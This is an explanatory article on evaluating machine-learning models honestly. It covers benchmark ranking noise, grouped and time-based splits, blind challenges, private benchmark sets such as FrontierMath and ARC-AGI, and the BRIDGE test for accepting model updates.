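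Many benchmarks are too small to separate their leaders. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analysed 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the paper attributes about 0.9 points of that score to selection bias. It placed 13 models in the leading group and found that the models tied for ninth could plausibly rank anywhere from 5th to 21st. When two models' results differ on 10% of the 500 tasks, a paired test reliably detects only score differences of about four points or more.

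### Why can an unopened test set still mislead?

The calculations above assume independent examples, and random splits often break that assumption. Suppose a hospital has ten scans of each patient and puts a random 20% of all scans into the test set. For almost every test scan, the training set then contains other scans of the same patient. A network can learn to recognize the patient and repeat the diagnosis, so it scores well on the test set and badly on new patients, even if nobody looked at the test set beforehand.

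Putting all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split prevents that patient's data from leaking between training and test. The same applies to spam from one sender or photographs from one camera. For molecules, *Mol-JEPA* (2026) groups compounds with similar structures and then assigns whole groups to training or test.

A grouped split usually gives a lower score and a wider error margin. Five hundred scans of 50 patients may provide little more information than 50 independent examples. The grouping should match how people will use the model. For example, a filter that will only receive mail from known senders doesn't need a test on new senders.

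Dates matter for a similar reason. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, compared two kinds of five-fold cross-validation on pure noise, which no model can predict. The reported correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.32 when the time points were shuffled and 0.004 when each fold was one unbroken stretch of time.

Overlapping labels can produce this effect. If the label is a share's return over the next 20 days, the labels of two neighbouring days share 19 daily returns, and shuffling puts many neighbours on opposite sides of the split. Folds of consecutive days have this problem only at their edges. Analysts can remove most of it by deleting training examples whose label periods overlap the test period (purging) and leaving a further gap (an embargo).

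Purging doesn't help when the data change over time. A spam filter trained on June's mail and tested on May's may have learned to catch tricks that nobody had seen in May. For a model that will predict the future, the safest order is to train on the oldest data, tune on newer data and test on the newest.

Li proved that if training data always come before test data, the smallest training set and the share of data used for testing can't add up to more than 100%. A developer can test on more periods by repeatedly training on everything up to a date and testing on the next block, but the early models then have little training data. If the test blocks cover the whole series, the average training set has less than half of the data.

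### Blind challenges

Test labels can't leak if they don't exist yet, so the strictest test is to collect all the predictions before measuring the outcomes. A more practical option is to use measurements that exist but are unpublished. OpenADMET, an open-science project on how drugs behave in the body, runs competitions that do this, called blind challenges. *A computational community blind challenge on pan-coronavirus drug discovery data* describes one that used data from an antiviral research programme. Such a challenge prevents leakage only if everyone who can see the measurements keeps them secret and doesn't compete.

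OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* reports that the ExpansionRx challenge of 2025–2026 drew more than 370 participants and 4,000 submissions, about 11 per participant. The data came from the company Expansion Therapeutics. Participants used molecules from early in its research to predict nine properties of later ones, so the challenge also had a split by time. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) reports 25,000 measurements on more than 7,000 compounds. Its *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* says one successful team chose a time-based split for its own validation, partly because it matched the final test.

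Secrecy doesn't make the ranking precise. OpenADMET's analysis of May 2026, *Peak Performance or Just Noise?*, found that the margins between top entries in such challenges are often smaller than the noise in the data. It recommends two ways to compare entries:

- **A paired bootstrap** draws test compounds at random with replacement, scores both models on the same draw and records the difference. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If it includes zero, the data don't settle which model is better.
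- **A permutation test** swaps the two models' predictions on a random half or so of the compounds and recalculates the difference. If random swaps often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real one could be chance.

According to the analysis, ordinary bootstrap methods make it easy to find false differences by accident. For example, an analyst might treat 1,000 bootstrap scores as 1,000 independent experiments. Almost any gap will then appear statistically significant, because the analyst can add resamples without adding data.

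A challenge's test set is blind only until its labels are published. The organizers published the ExpansionRx data in July 2026, and *Mol-JEPA* already uses them as a benchmark. Later researchers can tune on these labels, as on any public test set, so further blind tests require new measurements. Another challenge, on the liver enzymes called CYPs, was under way by August.

### Private portions of AI benchmarks

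ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzles. It publishes some tasks, keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, and reserves a private set for its prize competition. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set. Entrants' code runs on it without internet access, and entrants must publish that code before they get their official scores.

When ARC Prize tests a company's model, the semi-private tasks pass through that company's servers. The company must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that limited leakage is possible. Partly for this reason, it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. When it verifies an outside submission, it also checks that the public and semi-private scores agree (to within three points on ARC-AGI-2). It tracks the gap between these scores over time and treats narrowing as a possible sign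 of exposure. This is weak evidence, because the gap also narrows when models come close to solving both sets.

ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. If a company tests a model before releasing it, ARC Prize publishes the score within 30 days of the public release. No deadline applies if the company never releases the model, so the rule by itself doesn't prevent the selective reporting that critics found on Chatbot Arena.

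The best-documented dispute over access concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, gives its account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and it had the solutions, except those to a planned holdout of 50 problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material, in a reply quoted in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

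A developer can keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to choose between checkpoints. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can check only by comparing its models' scores on problems whose solutions it has with their scores on problems whose solutions it doesn't have.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison on the first version of the benchmark. In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that only Epoch had. Neither difference is statistically significant. With 53 problems in the smaller group, the gap in the easier tiers would have to be about 15 points to be significant, so the holdout could detect only a large advantage.

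Keeping the problems secret also let errors remain in them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

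Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, came out in 2025 with 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has no private set, because its tasks and their solutions come from public code. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, also from 2025, launched with 731 public tasks, 858 held-out ones and 276 from the private code of companies that had agreed to take part. For the two benchmarks with private sets, outsiders have to trust the organizers about who has used those sets.

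### When the result disappoints

Suppose the spam developer needs 96% and the test gives 94.7%. The developer should report the 94.7%, whatever happens next. If a bug caused the low score, such as a wrong file path, the developer can fix it and score the filter again, but should report both results.

Once the developer uses the test set to improve the filter, the set becomes a validation set. The developer can still tune on its 2,000 labelled messages or add them to the training data. The next filter needs a new test set, ideally of mail that arrived after the developer finished that filter. Shuffling and re-splitting the old messages doesn't produce a new test set, because they have already influenced the filter.

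OpenADMET's 2026 challenge on PXR, a protein involved in drug interactions, used two sets of test compounds. The organizers used the first set to score a live leaderboard, then released its labels for training and kept the second set for the final ranking. A developer who expects several attempts can similarly divide the test data in advance. Three unused sets of 2,000 messages allow three clean tests, though each has a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 0.3 for one set of 6,000.

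When new data aren't available, the developer can still disclose how the test data have already been used. In one of Sunaryono's experiments, a run on 12 medical tasks failed to meet a criterion he had set in advance. He then changed the main metric, doubled the number of trials per task and reran the experiment on the same tasks, this time passing. He calls the second run a re-test rather than an independent confirmation, which is accurate because the first failure had influenced the new design.

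### Updating a model that is already in use

A deployed spam filter needs regular updates, and each one raises the question of whether the new version is really better. In Sunaryono's experiments, about an eighth to a quarter of the updates that raised the validation score were false improvements, meaning that they brought no gain on separate data. His method, BRIDGE, is a test that an update must pass before it replaces the current model. It uses 1,800 labelled examples that played no part in training:

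1. Divide the examples into three folds of 600.
2. Choose the best of 173 candidate updates on two of the folds, and compare it with the current model on the third. Do this three times, so that each fold serves once for the comparison.
3. Pool the three comparisons, resample the results 20,000 times and find the 5th percentile of the gain.
4. Accept an update only if that percentile is above 0.5 points. Choose the version to deploy using all 1,800 examples.

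In each of the five collections of datasets, at most 1.7% of the updates that BRIDGE accepted were false improvements. McNemar's test assumes that the two models were fixed before anyone saw the data, and it did much worse when the same examples had already been used to choose the update. On 11 new datasets, 12.0% of the updates that McNemar's test accepted were false improvements, compared with 1.1% for BRIDGE.

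BRIDGE also rejects many real improvements. On those 11 datasets, it accepted about 25 updates per 100 decisions that gained more than half a point, compared with about 60 when Sunaryono accepted everything that scored better. A simpler rule, which chooses the update on two thirds of the examples and tests it on the rest, was about as safe as BRIDGE, with 1.3% false improvements, but accepted only about half as many updates. A corrected t-test, which also separates choosing from judging, accepted more updates than BRIDGE with 2.3% false improvements, an error rate not significantly different from BRIDGE's. The evidence is therefore stronger for separating choosing from judging than for BRIDGE's particular way of doing it.

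Passing the test doesn't mean an update is worth having. On the medical tasks, the accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000. They found about 91 more true cases but added 197 false alarms. This counted as an improvement because the metric gave one true case the same weight as four false alarms, but a clinic with few staff might disagree with that weighting.

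Sunaryono tested single updates, not a long series of releases. The same 1,800 examples gradually become less useful as a test if a developer judges every monthly update on them. Small losses can also add up when each version only has to match the one before it. A developer can guard against both problems by labelling some recent mail for each release, comparing the new filter with the current and original versions on it, and then moving those messages into the validation or training data.
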